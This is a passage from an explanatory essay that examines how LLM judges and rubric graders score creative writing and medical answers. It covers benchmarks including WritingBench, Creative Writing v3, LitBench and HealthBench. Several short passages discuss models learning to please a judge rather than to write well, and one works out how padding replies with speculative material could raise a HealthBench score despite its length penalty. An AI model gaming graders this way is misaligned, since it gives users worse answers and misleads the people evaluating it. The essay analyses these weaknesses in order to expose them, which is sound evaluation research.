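The tailored criteria clearly did better, even though domain experts had written the other two sets. But the 87% doesn't measure how well the judge separates two good writers. The researchers drew the answers at random from different models, and the 16 models they evaluated averaged from 4.97 to 8.55, so many of the pairs were probably easy to judge. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with people much less often when the models were close in strength.

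The published scores come from the critic, a small 7-billion-parameter judge that Wu and colleagues trained on 50,000 examples to make scoring cheaper. They limit its input to 2,048 tokens for stability, but an average request alone uses three-quarters of that, and many models can write about 3,000 tokens. If the limit covers both the request and the answer, the critic scores many texts without their endings.

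WritingBench best measures whether a text follows instructions. The leading models scored up to 9.0 on format criteria and generally lower on content criteria, such as depth and the use of source material. Literature and art was the lowest-scoring domain. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method is imprecise on complicated length requirements, such as a separate word count for each section, which a program could check better.

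Wu and colleagues also used the critic to select training data. They kept the better-scoring half of 24,000 examples and trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on it. The model's score rose from 6.35 to 8.49, above ChatGPT-4o (8.16) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (7.71). They present this as evidence that the critic recognises good writing, but training on all 24,000 examples gave 8.45, so nearly all of the gain came from the data rather than the critic's selection. On a second writing benchmark, the two trained models tied at 4.65. The selection did halve the amount of data without lowering the score on either benchmark.

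It is harder to believe that the small model really writes better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It may have learned to write the kind of answer the critic scores highly, and only human readers could settle that. Scores on both writing benchmarks also rise when developers train small models on rubrics, as in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026).

### Creative Writing v3: stories in pairs

Samuel Paech's Creative Writing v3 belongs to a family of tests called EQ-Bench. In the previous version, the judge could no longer tell the best models apart. Paech therefore wrote 32 prompts to expose language models' weaknesses, according to *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?*, a Japanese guide that quotes the benchmark's documentation. These weaknesses include writing humour and romance, keeping track of where people are in a room, and using unusual first-person narrators. Each model answers every prompt three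 times, producing 96 pieces.

The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, first scores each piece on its own against a rubric. Strong models get similar scores at this stage, so the scores only set a new model's provisional rating. The judge then compares the new model's pieces with those of similarly rated models, picking the better piece on each of nine criteria and marking the margin with one to five plus signs. Six criteria are merits: convincing characters, originality, writing quality, coherence, following the prompt, and atmosphere. The other three reward a piece for avoiding clichés, showy verbosity and too many metaphors.

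The program calculates ratings from the results with Glicko, a chess rating system that resembles Elo but also tracks how uncertain each rating is. Larger margins count for more, and the program repeats the comparisons until the rating settles. It then rescales all ratings so that DeepSeek-R1 has 1500 and a small model, Ministral-3B, has 200. This keeps the numbers steady as new models are added, but it stretches the scale, so a 100-point lead may not mean the same chance of winning as in chess. A full evaluation costs about $10.

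Other researchers use the comparison prompt but not the ratings. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), the judge compares two stories on eight criteria, and the story with more plus signs in total wins. The researchers sample seven verdicts for each comparison because a single verdict is noisy.

The program cuts every piece to 4,000 characters, or roughly 700 words, which stops models from winning by length but also means the judge never reads the ending of a longer story. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) notes that the benchmark also includes a measure against position bias. The documentation acknowledges other biases that the benchmark does not correct for. The judge may prefer its own writing, cheerful or dark stories, or the stock phrases of other language models, and it marks down models that lean towards erotica. The benchmark tests only English,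 and models tuned for roleplay tend to score poorly because they write more casual prose. Paech also warns users: "It doesn't represent your taste. The judge has its own taste & biases."

The Creative Writing v3 rating may partly measure general ability rather than writing in particular. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* reports a correlation of 0.77 across models between the rating and scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Some overlap is natural, since a model that loses track of a plot will probably fail at reasoning too. Human votes on creative writing in Chatbot Arena correlate with MMLU-Pro even more strongly, so the overlap isn't unique to the LLM judge. But scores on a third test, in which stories must include a set of required elements, have a correlation of only 0.47 with MMLU-Pro. Someone who already knows how capable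 a model is in general therefore learns less from its Creative Writing v3 rating than they might assume from the leaderboard.

### What a judge misses when it reads one story at a time

A judge that compares one story from each model at a time can't detect that a model keeps writing the same story. Suppose a model answers every request for a story about loneliness with a good story about a lighthouse keeper. The model wins most of its comparisons, but a person who asks it for ten stories about loneliness gets ten about lighthouse keepers, and so does every other user who asks.

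*Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, an essay on gwern.net, criticises benchmarks in general for scoring each output in isolation, so that they don't penalise mode collapse, in which a model keeps producing the same few outputs. The essay argues that this is one reason users' opinions of models differ so much from the scores.

Creative Writing v3 partly answers the complaint. Beside each rating, it reports how often a model repeats words and phrases across its 96 pieces and how often the model uses expressions that language models generally overuse. These counts would detect a repeated sentence or simile, but not the recurring lighthouse keeper if the wording changed each time.

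Measuring variety directly takes many answers to the same prompt. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, generated 16 answers per prompt and averaged three measures: how similar the answers are in meaning, how often one answer implies another, and how many different word sequences they contain. They tested old 7-billion-parameter models on general instructions and got similar averages for all the training methods. Earlier work they cite found that training on preferences can improve stories but make them less varied. If so, training a model to win comparisons could raise its rating while making it duller to use.

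### Judges on pairs without obvious errors

Almost any judge will mark down a story that contains grammatical errors or ignores the prompt. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines how judges choose between texts without such clues. Its test, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, in genres including fiction, poetry, scripts, advertising and speeches.

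Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automatic filter discarded the roughly 15% that had serious grammatical errors, factual errors or clear departures from the prompt. Eleven annotators, after eight hours of training, scored the rest from 0 (elementary) to 3 (creative and fit to publish). Ying and colleagues kept a pair of texts only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same one, the texts' scores were at least a point apart, and their lengths were not too different.

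They tested 14 LLM judges and seven reward models, which are trained on people's choices to score another model's outputs during its training. Four of the reward models output only a score. The other three, called generative, write out their reasoning first. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| **LLM judges** | | |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 68.7% | 62.5% |
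| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.7% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 4, with reasoning | 61.0% | 56.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.3% | 52.0% |
| o3, high reasoning effort | 48.1% | 42.0% |
| **Reward models that output only a score** | | |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| **Generative reward models** | | |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8% | 73.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.5% | 62.6% |
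| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8% | 50.3% |

The judges averaged 53.9% and the score-only reward models 52.7%, and Ying and colleagues describe both as no better than chance. That description doesn't fit the best judges or o3. Doubao scored 68.7%, well above the 50% expected from guessing, given a standard error of about 1.4 points with 1,200 pairs. On the Chinese pairs, o3 scored 42.0%, about four standard errors below 50%, so it seems to have regularly preferred the kind of text that the annotators found less creative.

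The paper's abstract also claims that generative reward models reach 81.8%, but only one of the three did, and only in English. The three averaged about 65% across both languages, so writing out its reasoning may not explain why the best one succeeded. LLM judges with reasoning did no better than those without it.

Two of the score-only reward models have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Nearly all the percentages for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, so one reward model's 18.2%, which the paper uses to show how unstable models are across genres, is probably two pairs out of eleven. The English scripts are few as well, but the judges' errors on them were shared, with 13 of the 14 choosing the annotators' favourite less than half the time.

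The matching for length was also loose. Preferred English texts varied in length about three times as much as the rejected ones, which would be impossible if both texts in every pair were equally long. The annotators had also worked through 50 practice examples and detailed guidelines for each genre, while the judges were told to consider creativity, style and emotional effect. Part of the gap may therefore come from how the annotators learned to use the scale. *LongJudgeBench*, described in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), now includes 263 of the pairs, so newer judges can be tested on them.

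### Stories that Reddit readers preferred

Judges did much better on a different collection of stories. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) used the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, where people post stories in response to prompts and readers vote for the ones they like. Its test set has 2,480 pairs of stories by human writers, and its training set has another 43,827 pairs.

Stories posted earlier have more time to collect votes, so Fein and colleagues used a pair only if the story with more votes was posted later. They also required at least ten votes per story and a difference of at least 25%. The winner was still the longer story in 65% of the pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often and always picking the longer one would do no better than chance.

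The best LLM judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the winner in 73% of pairs. GPT-4.1 managed 70% and Llama 3.1 8B 58%. Fein and colleagues then trained reward models on the larger set. The standard kind gives each story a score r, and training minimises

loss = −log( logistic( r_preferred − r_other ) )

which pushes the preferred story's score above the other's. If the preferred story leads by one point, the model is treating it as 73% likely to win. The best of these models, with only 8 billion parameters, reached 78%. When Fein and colleagues trained generative models to explain their choice first, accuracy fell to 72%. Good reasoning about a story doesn't seem to be what these models lack.

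Careful selection of the pairs mattered more than their number. A small model levelled off at 65% when trained on 395,000 pairs selected without regard to timing, and at 70% when trained on 1.03 million pairs selected with regard to timing but not length. Both versions did worse than one trained on the 43,827 filtered pairs, and the version trained without the length filter learned to pick the longer story in most cases.

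Judges got around 70% here and barely more than 50% on WritingPreferenceBench partly because the stories on Reddit differ more. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found losing stories that were dry, confusing or crowded with characters, while winners often had a twist or a good joke. The texts in WritingPreferenceBench came from language models and had passed a filter for errors, which leaves fewer differences to notice. The Reddit judges also had an advantage because Fein and colleagues tried six prompts and used the best one for each family of models. Three of the six had the judge predict which story would get more votes, which a judge can do without preferring that story itself.

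The reward model was less successful with stories by language models. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used the reward model to select the best and worst. When 46 paid readers compared the two, they preferred the reward model's top choice 56.4% of the time. Individual readers' choices are noisier than vote totals, so this isn't directly comparable with 78%. Still, the margin is small for the top and bottom of 64 stories, and someone who used this model to pick the best story would often not notice the benefit.

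### Professional writers against the judge

Professional writers may judge prose differently from Reddit readers, who vote for what entertains them. Surge AI, which has a platform of expert raters, found that Creative Writing v3's judge agreed with professional writers as little as 43% of the time. The company has a stake in the result because it runs a competing leaderboard, Hemingway-bench, based on more than 5,000 blind comparisons by screenwriters, poets, copyeditors and other writers. Surge AI's wording, "as little as", also suggests that 43% was the lowest figure it found. The company says the judge is based on Claude 3.7, which is older than the Claude Sonnet 4 named in the Japanese guide.

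Its examples are more informative than the percentage. One prompt asked for a short story about moving from high school to college in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. Several writers all preferred Gemini 3 Flash's story to one by a model then ranked second on Creative Writing v3. One writer complained that the losing story had four metaphors in its first five sentences, many of them nonsensical, and that it ended years after college, when the narrator had a law degree and an ex-wife.

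The judge chose the overwritten story on seven of the nine criteria. If we add up the plus signs, as in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, that story won by 28 to 3. The 3 came from the criteria on verbosity and excess metaphor, where the judge preferred Gemini's story, so it did detect the fault that bothered the writers most. But it gave that fault little weight, and it awarded the overwritten story four plus signs for following a prompt that the story had largely abandoned. This resembles what Feuer and colleagues found on Arena-Hard, where reversing a fact lowered an answer's score far less than a rude tone did.

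In another example, a distraught mother wanted to text her partner. The judge preferred a reply laid out like an FAQ page, and praised its organisation and transitions. This example is weaker evidence against the benchmark, because Paech never meant fiction criteria such as "world and atmosphere" to be applied to text messages. The examples show that the judge can make mistakes that writers find obvious, but not how often, because Surge AI chose which ones to print.

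In 2025, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu put together several tests of writing quality, mostly from language models' drafts and edits to those drafts, with labels from expert writers. Fein and colleagues used these tests on their best reward model, which had matched Reddit voters' choices on 78% of pairs.

| Test | Pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Style-Mimic | 301 | 66.8% |
| LM Arena | 1,959 | 53.8% |
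| Synthetic-Mirror | 1,122 | 50.2% |
| LAMP-Test | 1,210 | 47.8% |
| Art-or-Artifice | 144 | 47.2% |

On four of the five, a model that had learned what ordinary readers like performed close to chance. The drop may be due as much to the texts as to the experts, because the texts also changed, from complete stories by human writers to edited drafts by machines. The reward model was also poor at predicting how paid readers in Fein and colleagues' own study chose between machine-written stories, and those readers weren't experts. Showing that ordinary readers and professionals want different things would require both groups to judge the same pairs.

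Surge AI argues that ordinary voters miss flaws because Arena users often spend only seconds on a comparison, which favours confident prose over coherence. The company has seen a story in which a character sits down in a diner booth and later falls off a chair that was never there. A hurried reader might miss this, and so might a judge that sees only the first 4,000 characters. But a slow reader without literary training would probably notice, so some of what looks like expertise may just be careful reading.

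### Whose taste does a single judge represent?

A more basic objection is that writing has no single quality to measure. Suppose three readers rank a plain story, a lush one and a funny one from best to worst. The first ranks them plain, lush, funny; the second lush, funny, plain; and the third funny, plain, lush. Two of the three prefer plain to lush, two prefer lush to funny, and two prefer funny to plain. A rating system would give all three stories the same score, although every reader has a clear favourite. Wu and colleagues make a milder point about WritingBench, that when two answers are both decent, annotators fall back on personal preferences and no score can match all users.

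Using one judge for everything hides such differences. If 60% of readers prefer spare prose and 40% prefer rich prose, a judge that scores rich prose higher will rank a florid model first, even though most readers would prefer a plainer one. A judge that scored spare prose higher would match the majority's taste, but its ranking would still be wrong for the other 40%.

Asking the judge to consider a particular reader instead can also mislead. In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) told a model to act as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about the user. A judge scoring how well the answers suited that user gave them an average of 1.78, compared with 0.81 for ordinary answers. The judge had apparently mistaken generally appealing writing for writing tailored to the user.

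Their benchmark, whose full name is Arbitrary Preference Mapping, works around this with simulated users. Each user has traits that show in the way they write, such as enthusiasm, and a hidden table C links the traits to preferences about answers, such as how persuasive they should be. If a is the list of a user's traits, the preferences are

p = C · a

and an answer's score is the sum, over all the qualities, of the user's preference for a quality times the judge's rating of how much of that quality the answer has. The researchers fill in the signs of C at random and draw a new table for each run. Enthusiastic users may want persuasive answers in one run and dislike them in the next.

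This cancels the judge's bias. If the judge rates every answer two points too high on persuasiveness, the error raises the score for users who like persuasion and lowers it by the same amount for users who dislike it, so it averages out to zero over many tables. A model that ignores the user therefore has an expected score of zero, whatever the judge's taste. Only a model that works out preferences from the user's earlier messages can do better. The best method Spohn and colleagues tried guesses the user's strongest preference and turns it into an instruction. With the larger of two models, it beat the impersonal version for about 64% of users, excluding ties (1.79 wins for every loss).

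These users are simulated and their preferences are arbitrary by design, so we can't learn from the study how much real readers disagree. But it does make clear that an ordinary writing leaderboard in effect assumes every reader has the judge's p.

LitBench has the same problem, except that its preferences come from a crowd instead of a judge. Fein and colleagues found that inner reflection, witty dialogue and warm family relationships predicted a winning story, while a sustained first-person narrator and long passages of world-building predicted a losing one. Many admired novels have a first-person narrator throughout, and plenty of fantasy readers want world-building, so these preferences look specific to one forum that reads stories of about 550 words.

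The usual reply is that taste is less arbitrary than this suggests. Fein and colleagues point to a 1982 study by the psychologist Teresa Amabile, in which expert readers agreed closely when they ranked poems and prose. The 2025 preprint of *LitBench* adds that creative writing programmes at different universities assign much the same books. The reading lists are weak evidence, since teachers who studied the same canon will pass it on, and a shared list of great books doesn't help much in choosing between two competent drafts. Amabile's study is better evidence because its readers judged actual pieces.

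A more modest reply is that readers can agree on faults even if they disagree about merits. Hardly anyone wants a cliché in every paragraph, a metaphor that makes no sense or a continuity error such as a chair that appears from nowhere. A benchmark that reliably detected these faults would be useful to people with very different tastes, and the three "avoids" criteria in Creative Writing v3 are an attempt to detect them.

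However, faults of this kind decide fewer comparisons as models improve. Ying and colleagues' filter for plain errors removed only about 15% of the texts, and on the rest the judges on average did barely better than chance. Even among amateur stories on Reddit, Fein and colleagues found that a story more often lost for being dry than for grammatical errors or incoherence. An LLM judge can therefore tell a weak writer from a competent one with some confidence, but its ranking of the best models depends mostly on taste. Creative Writing v3 lists counts of repetition and stock phrases beside its ratings, and a reader who can't stand either may learn more from the counts.

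## HealthBench: physicians' criteria applied by a model

Medical experts can write down much of what a good answer should contain before any model has answered, because people agree more about medical advice than about stories. Almost everyone would want a reply about crushing chest pain to mention calling an ambulance, for example. For HealthBench, released in May 2025, OpenAI had physicians write such criteria on a large scale.

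According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries on 5,000 conversations, covering 26 specialties and 49 languages. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reported that some conversations are synthetic and others come from people trying to make models fail. Each conversation ends with a message from a user, who may be a patient or a clinician, and the model under test writes the reply.

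### Two sources of judgment

The physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation, and assigned points to each, with negative points for errors or dangerous advice. The grader, GPT-4.1, only checks whether a reply meets each criterion.

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a public reimplementation, says that the grader sees the conversation, the reply and one criterion at a time. It also reports that 39% of the criteria concern completeness, 33% accuracy, 16% awareness of context (such as asking for a missing fact), 8% communication and 4% following instructions. A reply therefore earns most of its points for being thorough and correct, and few for being easy to read.

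Having physicians write the criteria and a model apply them leaves less room for the judge's taste, but doesn't remove it. Deciding whether an answer "explains the risks clearly" takes much more interpretation than checking whether it "gives the emergency number", which takes almost none.

The physicians' criteria can also be faulty. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 of the conversations for Japan and had physicians check every criterion. Over a third of the problems they corrected in quality control were faults in the original criteria. One criterion deducted 8 points for good first-aid advice. In another conversation, advice to stop a certain medicine earned 7 points under one criterion and lost 10 under another, so no reply could get full marks. The researchers blame such contradictions on several physicians writing criteria for the same conversation without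 reconciling them.

OpenAI also published two subsets. HealthBench Consensus has 3,671 conversations and uses only 34 criteria, which cover important behaviours on which physicians strongly agreed. HealthBench Hard has 1,000 conversations that even leading models handled badly.

### From verdicts to a score

The score for one reply is

score = (points of all the criteria it meets, positive and negative) ÷ (sum of all the positive points)

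Suppose a user who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache. The criteria and points in this example are invented.

| Criterion | Points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding | +8 | met |
| Suggests paracetamol instead | +5 | met |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | +4 | not met |
| Advises checking with a pharmacist or the warfarin clinic | +3 | met |
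| Says that an occasional ibuprofen is safe | −7 | met |

The reply earns 8 + 5 + 3 − 7 = 9 points out of a possible 20, or 0.45. Without the unsafe remark it would have scored 0.80. With the remark, but also mentioning the signs of bleeding, it would have scored 0.65, so useful advice can partly make up for a dangerous remark. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, calls this compensatory scoring and uses a threshold instead.

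A reply that meets only the last criterion scores −0.35. The benchmark includes negative scores in full when it averages across conversations, and limits only the final average to between 0 and 1.

Physicians scored poorly when they took the test themselves. Inspect Evals lists a score of 0.13 for physicians who wrote replies without AI. Physicians who could use OpenAI's April 2025 models scored 0.48, and the models alone scored 0.49. These scores probably exaggerate the difference in the quality of advice. At least part of the gap probably comes from brevity, since a doctor who answers a message in four sentences misses every criterion those sentences don't cover.

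The score does measure something that medical exams don't. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) compares many models under one grader. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest score on a set of difficult exam questions (71.3%) but only 23.1 on HealthBench Hard, while Claude Opus 5 scored 62.3% on the exam questions and 42.3 on HealthBench Hard. A model can evidently know the right answer and still not tell a patient everything the physicians listed, although longer replies also help a model cover more of the list.

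### How well the grader agrees with physicians

OpenAI published a test for graders along with the benchmark. It contains 29,511 cases in which a grader must decide whether a reply meets one of the consensus criteria, and two to five physicians labelled each case. Graders are scored by macro F1, averaged over the labels of individual physicians. A grader that guessed at random but marked the right share of criteria as met would score about 0.5.

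GPT-4.1 scores 0.709 for agreement with physicians, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026). *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026), a project that builds medical models from public data, reports 0.698 on the same test for Google's open model Gemma-4-31B. It also reports 0.672 for each physician compared with the others who had labelled the same case. So either model agrees with a physician slightly more than another physician does.

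That is good evidence that the models read these criteria about as well as physicians do. But OpenAI's test covers only the 34 consensus criteria, so it doesn't show how well a grader applies the others, nearly every one of which is used for just one conversation.

Physicians' agreement with each other is also a low standard for a model grader. In the Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians independently graded the same replies on 911 criteria. They gave the same verdict on 75.6%, with a kappa of 0.51, which is usually considered moderate agreement. Some of their disagreements were presumably about medicine and some about wording. A model that matches this level of agreement could still be wrong in many cases.

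Hisada and colleagues then settled the disagreements in a review led by physicians and tested nine grader set-ups against the result. All nine agreed with the reviewed verdicts more closely (a balanced F1 of 0.795 to 0.851) than the two physicians had agreed with each other (0.756). As in the MT-Bench study, the comparison favours the models, because a reviewed verdict contains fewer slips than one physician's. Model size didn't help much. The best grader was Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model with its reasoning switched off, and the worst was GPT-6.1-Sol.

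Agreement also doesn't show whether a grader's errors are lenient or strict. A grader that is always slightly too lenient can agree well with physicians and still raise every model's score.

### The same replies under another grader

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues could measure this because OpenAI had published HealthBench scores for its open model gpt-oss-120b. They ran the model themselves at the same low reasoning effort and graded its replies with two other models.

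| Grader | Full HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI's published scores) | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

Gemma's scores are 6.9 points higher than GPT-4.1's on the full set and 11.6 points higher on the hard set, but 6.4 points lower on the consensus criteria. Gemma is more lenient on criteria written for one conversation and stricter on the general ones, so adding a constant would not convert one grader's scores into the other's. GPT-4.1 graded different replies, but that explains little of the gap. Even at high reasoning effort, OpenAI's published scores were only 57.6 on the full set and 30.0 on the hard set. Gemma and Qwen graded the same replies but differed by almost 16 points on the hard set.

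Gemma and GPT-4.1 had almost the same macro F1 on the test comparing their grading with physicians'. From those scores alone, the two graders would seem interchangeable.

Inspect Evals' developers tried three graders on the same test, found no significant difference between them and kept an inexpensive one, GPT-4o-mini. Compared with OpenAI's published results, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 to 0.22 and o3's fell from 0.60 to about 0.51. On the hard set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 0.02 to about 0.21. Most of these runs used only 250 conversations, but the largest changes are far greater than the standard errors of about 0.02. A weaker grader seems to narrow the gap between strong and weak models.

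Two HealthBench scores are therefore comparable only if the same grader produced both, and many published scores come from different graders. The original benchmark uses GPT-4.1, the KMed-31B report uses GPT-5-mini, and Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues use Gemma. GPT-4.1 also comes from the same company as many of the models it grades, which may bias its scores in their favour.

### Japanese replies and criteria from elsewhere

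A physician's criterion can be right in one country and wrong in another. Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025), in *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, had GPT-4.1 translate all 5,000 conversations into Japanese, answer them in Japanese, and grade the answers against the original English criteria. The answers scored 0.446, compared with the 0.479 that OpenAI had published for the same model. Scores fell in all seven of the benchmark's themes, most of all in global health (from 0.398 to 0.338).

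One example suggests why. A user with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes asked what to eat, and the reply recommended lean meat, fish, tofu and natto, a dish of fermented soybeans. The grader marked a criterion about protein as not met, partly because the reply didn't mention tempeh, cottage cheese or Greek yogurt. The advice suited a Japanese patient, but the grader took the criterion's list of foods literally.

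However, the drop of 0.033 doesn't isolate the effect of language. The published score comes from conversations in many languages, and the Japanese figure comes from a single run. The model may also write slightly worse replies in Japanese.

The same study used Gemini 2.5 Flash to estimate how much of the benchmark suits Japan. It classed 82% of the conversations as usable without changes, but only 39% of the criteria. The 39% figure understates how many individual criteria are suitable. The criteria have 5,000 labels in total, one per conversation, so a single unsuitable criterion could put a whole list in the "needs adjustment" group. No Japanese physician checked the labels.

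The 2026 adaptation is much better evidence, because physicians reviewed it and because its design separates the effect of the criteria from the effect of the replies. In 44 of the 79 cases, the conversation was the same in the plain translation and the adapted version, so the researchers could grade identical replies under both sets of criteria. The grader reversed 7.3% of its verdicts on criteria whose wording hadn't changed, which is the noise from grading twice. It reversed 17.7% on criteria whose wording had changed, and 25.5% on those where the change adapted the criterion to Japanese practice.

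In one case, a user described acute chest pain, and Claude Opus 5.5 correctly advised calling 119, the Japanese ambulance number. The conversation originally came from Brazil, so the translated criterion for calling an ambulance, worth 9 points, required Brazilian numbers. The reply scored 0.51 under the translated criteria and 0.84 under the adapted ones. Across 18 models with three runs each, none of the 54 replies met the translated ambulance criterion, while 48 met the adapted one.

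This hardly changed the leaderboard. The average score rose by only 0.027, and the two rankings of the 18 models had a Kendall's tau of 0.82. An unfair criterion doesn't change the models' order if they all fail it. But the three best commercial models gained 0.07 to 0.08 and most of the others much less, so the translation understated the lead of the best models. The translation would also mislead anyone who used the individual verdicts to identify unsafe advice.

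### HealthBench Professional and the price of length

In April 2026 OpenAI added HealthBench Professional, which tests replies to clinicians and uses GPT-5.4 as the grader. It has 525 conversations that physicians wrote while trying out a chat assistant, and about a third are deliberate attempts to make the model fail. According to the abstract that Wizwand reproduces, OpenAI selected the 525 conversations from 15,079 candidates and favoured those that were difficult for its own recent models. That selection should, if anything, put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

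This time the physicians had unlimited time, web access and questions in their own specialty. They scored 43.7, compared with 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59 for OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians, as listed in Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*. *MDIA* (2026), a report on a competing diagnostic system, points out that OpenAI both sells models and runs the comparison, and that it published only overall scores, without the individual replies and verdicts.

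Long replies have more chances to meet a criterion, so OpenAI also introduced a correction:

adjusted score = raw score − 1.47 × (length in characters − 2,000) ÷ 500

A 4,000-character reply with a raw score of 60 is four 500-character steps above the 2,000-character baseline, so it loses 4 × 1.47 = 5.88 points and ends at 54.12. A 1,000-character reply with the same raw score is two steps below, so it gains 2.94 points and ends at 62.94. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), a comparison of medical AI systems, the evaluator adjusts the score of each reply, then averages the results and clips only the average.

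OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) extended the correction to the older benchmark, at a rate per 500 characters of 2.99 points for the full HealthBench, 3.92 for Hard and 0.20 for Consensus. Consensus scores thus barely depend on length, perhaps because leading models already score about 95 and have little room to improve.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms the same rates in September and gives these scores, which include a later correction to Astra's results.

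| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, adjusted | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| Professional, raw | 57.2 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
| Average length in characters | 3,818 | 3,228 | 3,185 |
| Full HealthBench, adjusted | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| Full HealthBench, raw | 58.4 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Average length in characters | 2,313 | 1,764 | 1,760 |

On HealthBench Professional, the models rank in the same order with and without the penalty. On the full HealthBench, GPT-5.5 has the highest raw score and the lowest adjusted one, so Astra improves on GPT-5.5 only when the penalty is applied. OpenAI believes that the full HealthBench is nearing a "noise ceiling" for the best models, where the remaining differences mostly reflect measurement error, and recommends HealthBench Professional. For comparison, a blog post by the software company Vellum lists adjusted Professional scores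 of 60.9 for Claude Fable 5 and 56.6 for Fable 5.1.

### A correction or another preference?

OpenAI found the rates by running several of its models at different verbosity settings and fitting a straight line to the scores. The line's slope measures how much a score rises when a model writes more. Subtracting the whole rise also removes credit for useful details, such as a drug interaction that a shorter reply left out. AlpacaEval's length control has the same weakness.

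The penalty is also too small to stop a model from adding speculative material to gain points. Suppose the positive criteria for a conversation add up to 20 points and a reply has missed one worth 5. Meeting it would raise the score by 25 points on the 100-point scale, while another 500 characters would lower it by 1.47. A speculative paragraph of that length therefore raises the expected score if it has more than a 6% chance of meeting that criterion and doesn't trigger a negative one. At the full HealthBench's penalty rate, the threshold is 12%.

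At the other extreme, the rule would give an empty reply that met no criteria 15.7 points on HealthBench Hard, where GPT-5.5 gets 31.5. No developer would release a model that gave empty replies, but the example shows that a straight line clearly can't be right for every length. *MDIA* suggests having clinicians check the relation between length and quality, and leaving references and appendices out of the length count when they help a reader verify the answer.

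There is some evidence that much of the length is padding. In *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, Michael Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained a small model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Its replies grew to an average of 3,869 characters. When they repeated the training with a penalty for length, the replies averaged 1,815 characters and the HealthBench score rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314. However, they cut off long replies at about 1,000 tokens, which may have lowered the score of the model trained without the penalty.

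The choice of length-penalty rate can determine whether a model's adjusted score improves. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues trained the open model Apertus-70B on medical questions, which raised its raw HealthBench score from 39.4 to 49.3 and lengthened its replies from 3,250 to 5,061 characters. They applied a rate of 1.47, which left a gain of 4.6 points, but OpenAI uses that rate for HealthBench Professional. With the 2.99 that OpenAI uses for the full HealthBench, the adjusted score would fall slightly, from about 31.9 to 31.0. Neither rate is certain to fit, because OpenAI derived both from its own models and Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used a different grader.

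The length adjustment makes verbosity less effective at raising scores, which any benchmark with 39% of its criteria on completeness needs. But the size of the penalty is based on patterns in the scores, not on asking clinicians or patients how much they want to read. A nurse in a hurry might set a larger penalty, and a specialist checking a rare interaction might set it at zero. OpenAI prints the raw score and average length beside the adjusted score, so readers can apply their own penalty.

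### MedHELM's jury

MedHELM, a collection of 121 medical tasks that clinicians helped to validate, uses a jury of several models instead of one grader. Gumus reports that the jury's ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.47 with clinicians' ratings, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. This measure of agreement is 1 when numerical ratings are identical and about 0 when they have nothing in common. On both MedHELM and HealthBench, models agree with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with one another, but the agreement isn't very strong.

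Combining several LLM judges can average out their individual biases, but not the biases they share. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues tested this on 576 pairs of replies where every clinician who reviewed the pair preferred the same reply. Gemma alone agreed with the clinicians with a kappa of 0.583. Adding two other models and taking a majority vote did not improve agreement (kappa 0.564).

Their results on safety are more worrying. Of the five qualities clinicians assessed, they agreed least on which of two replies was safer, with a kappa of only 0.306. Gemma's agreement with them was 0.311. A model can hardly learn which advice is dangerous from physicians' verdicts if the physicians agree so little.

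### Patients' outcomes

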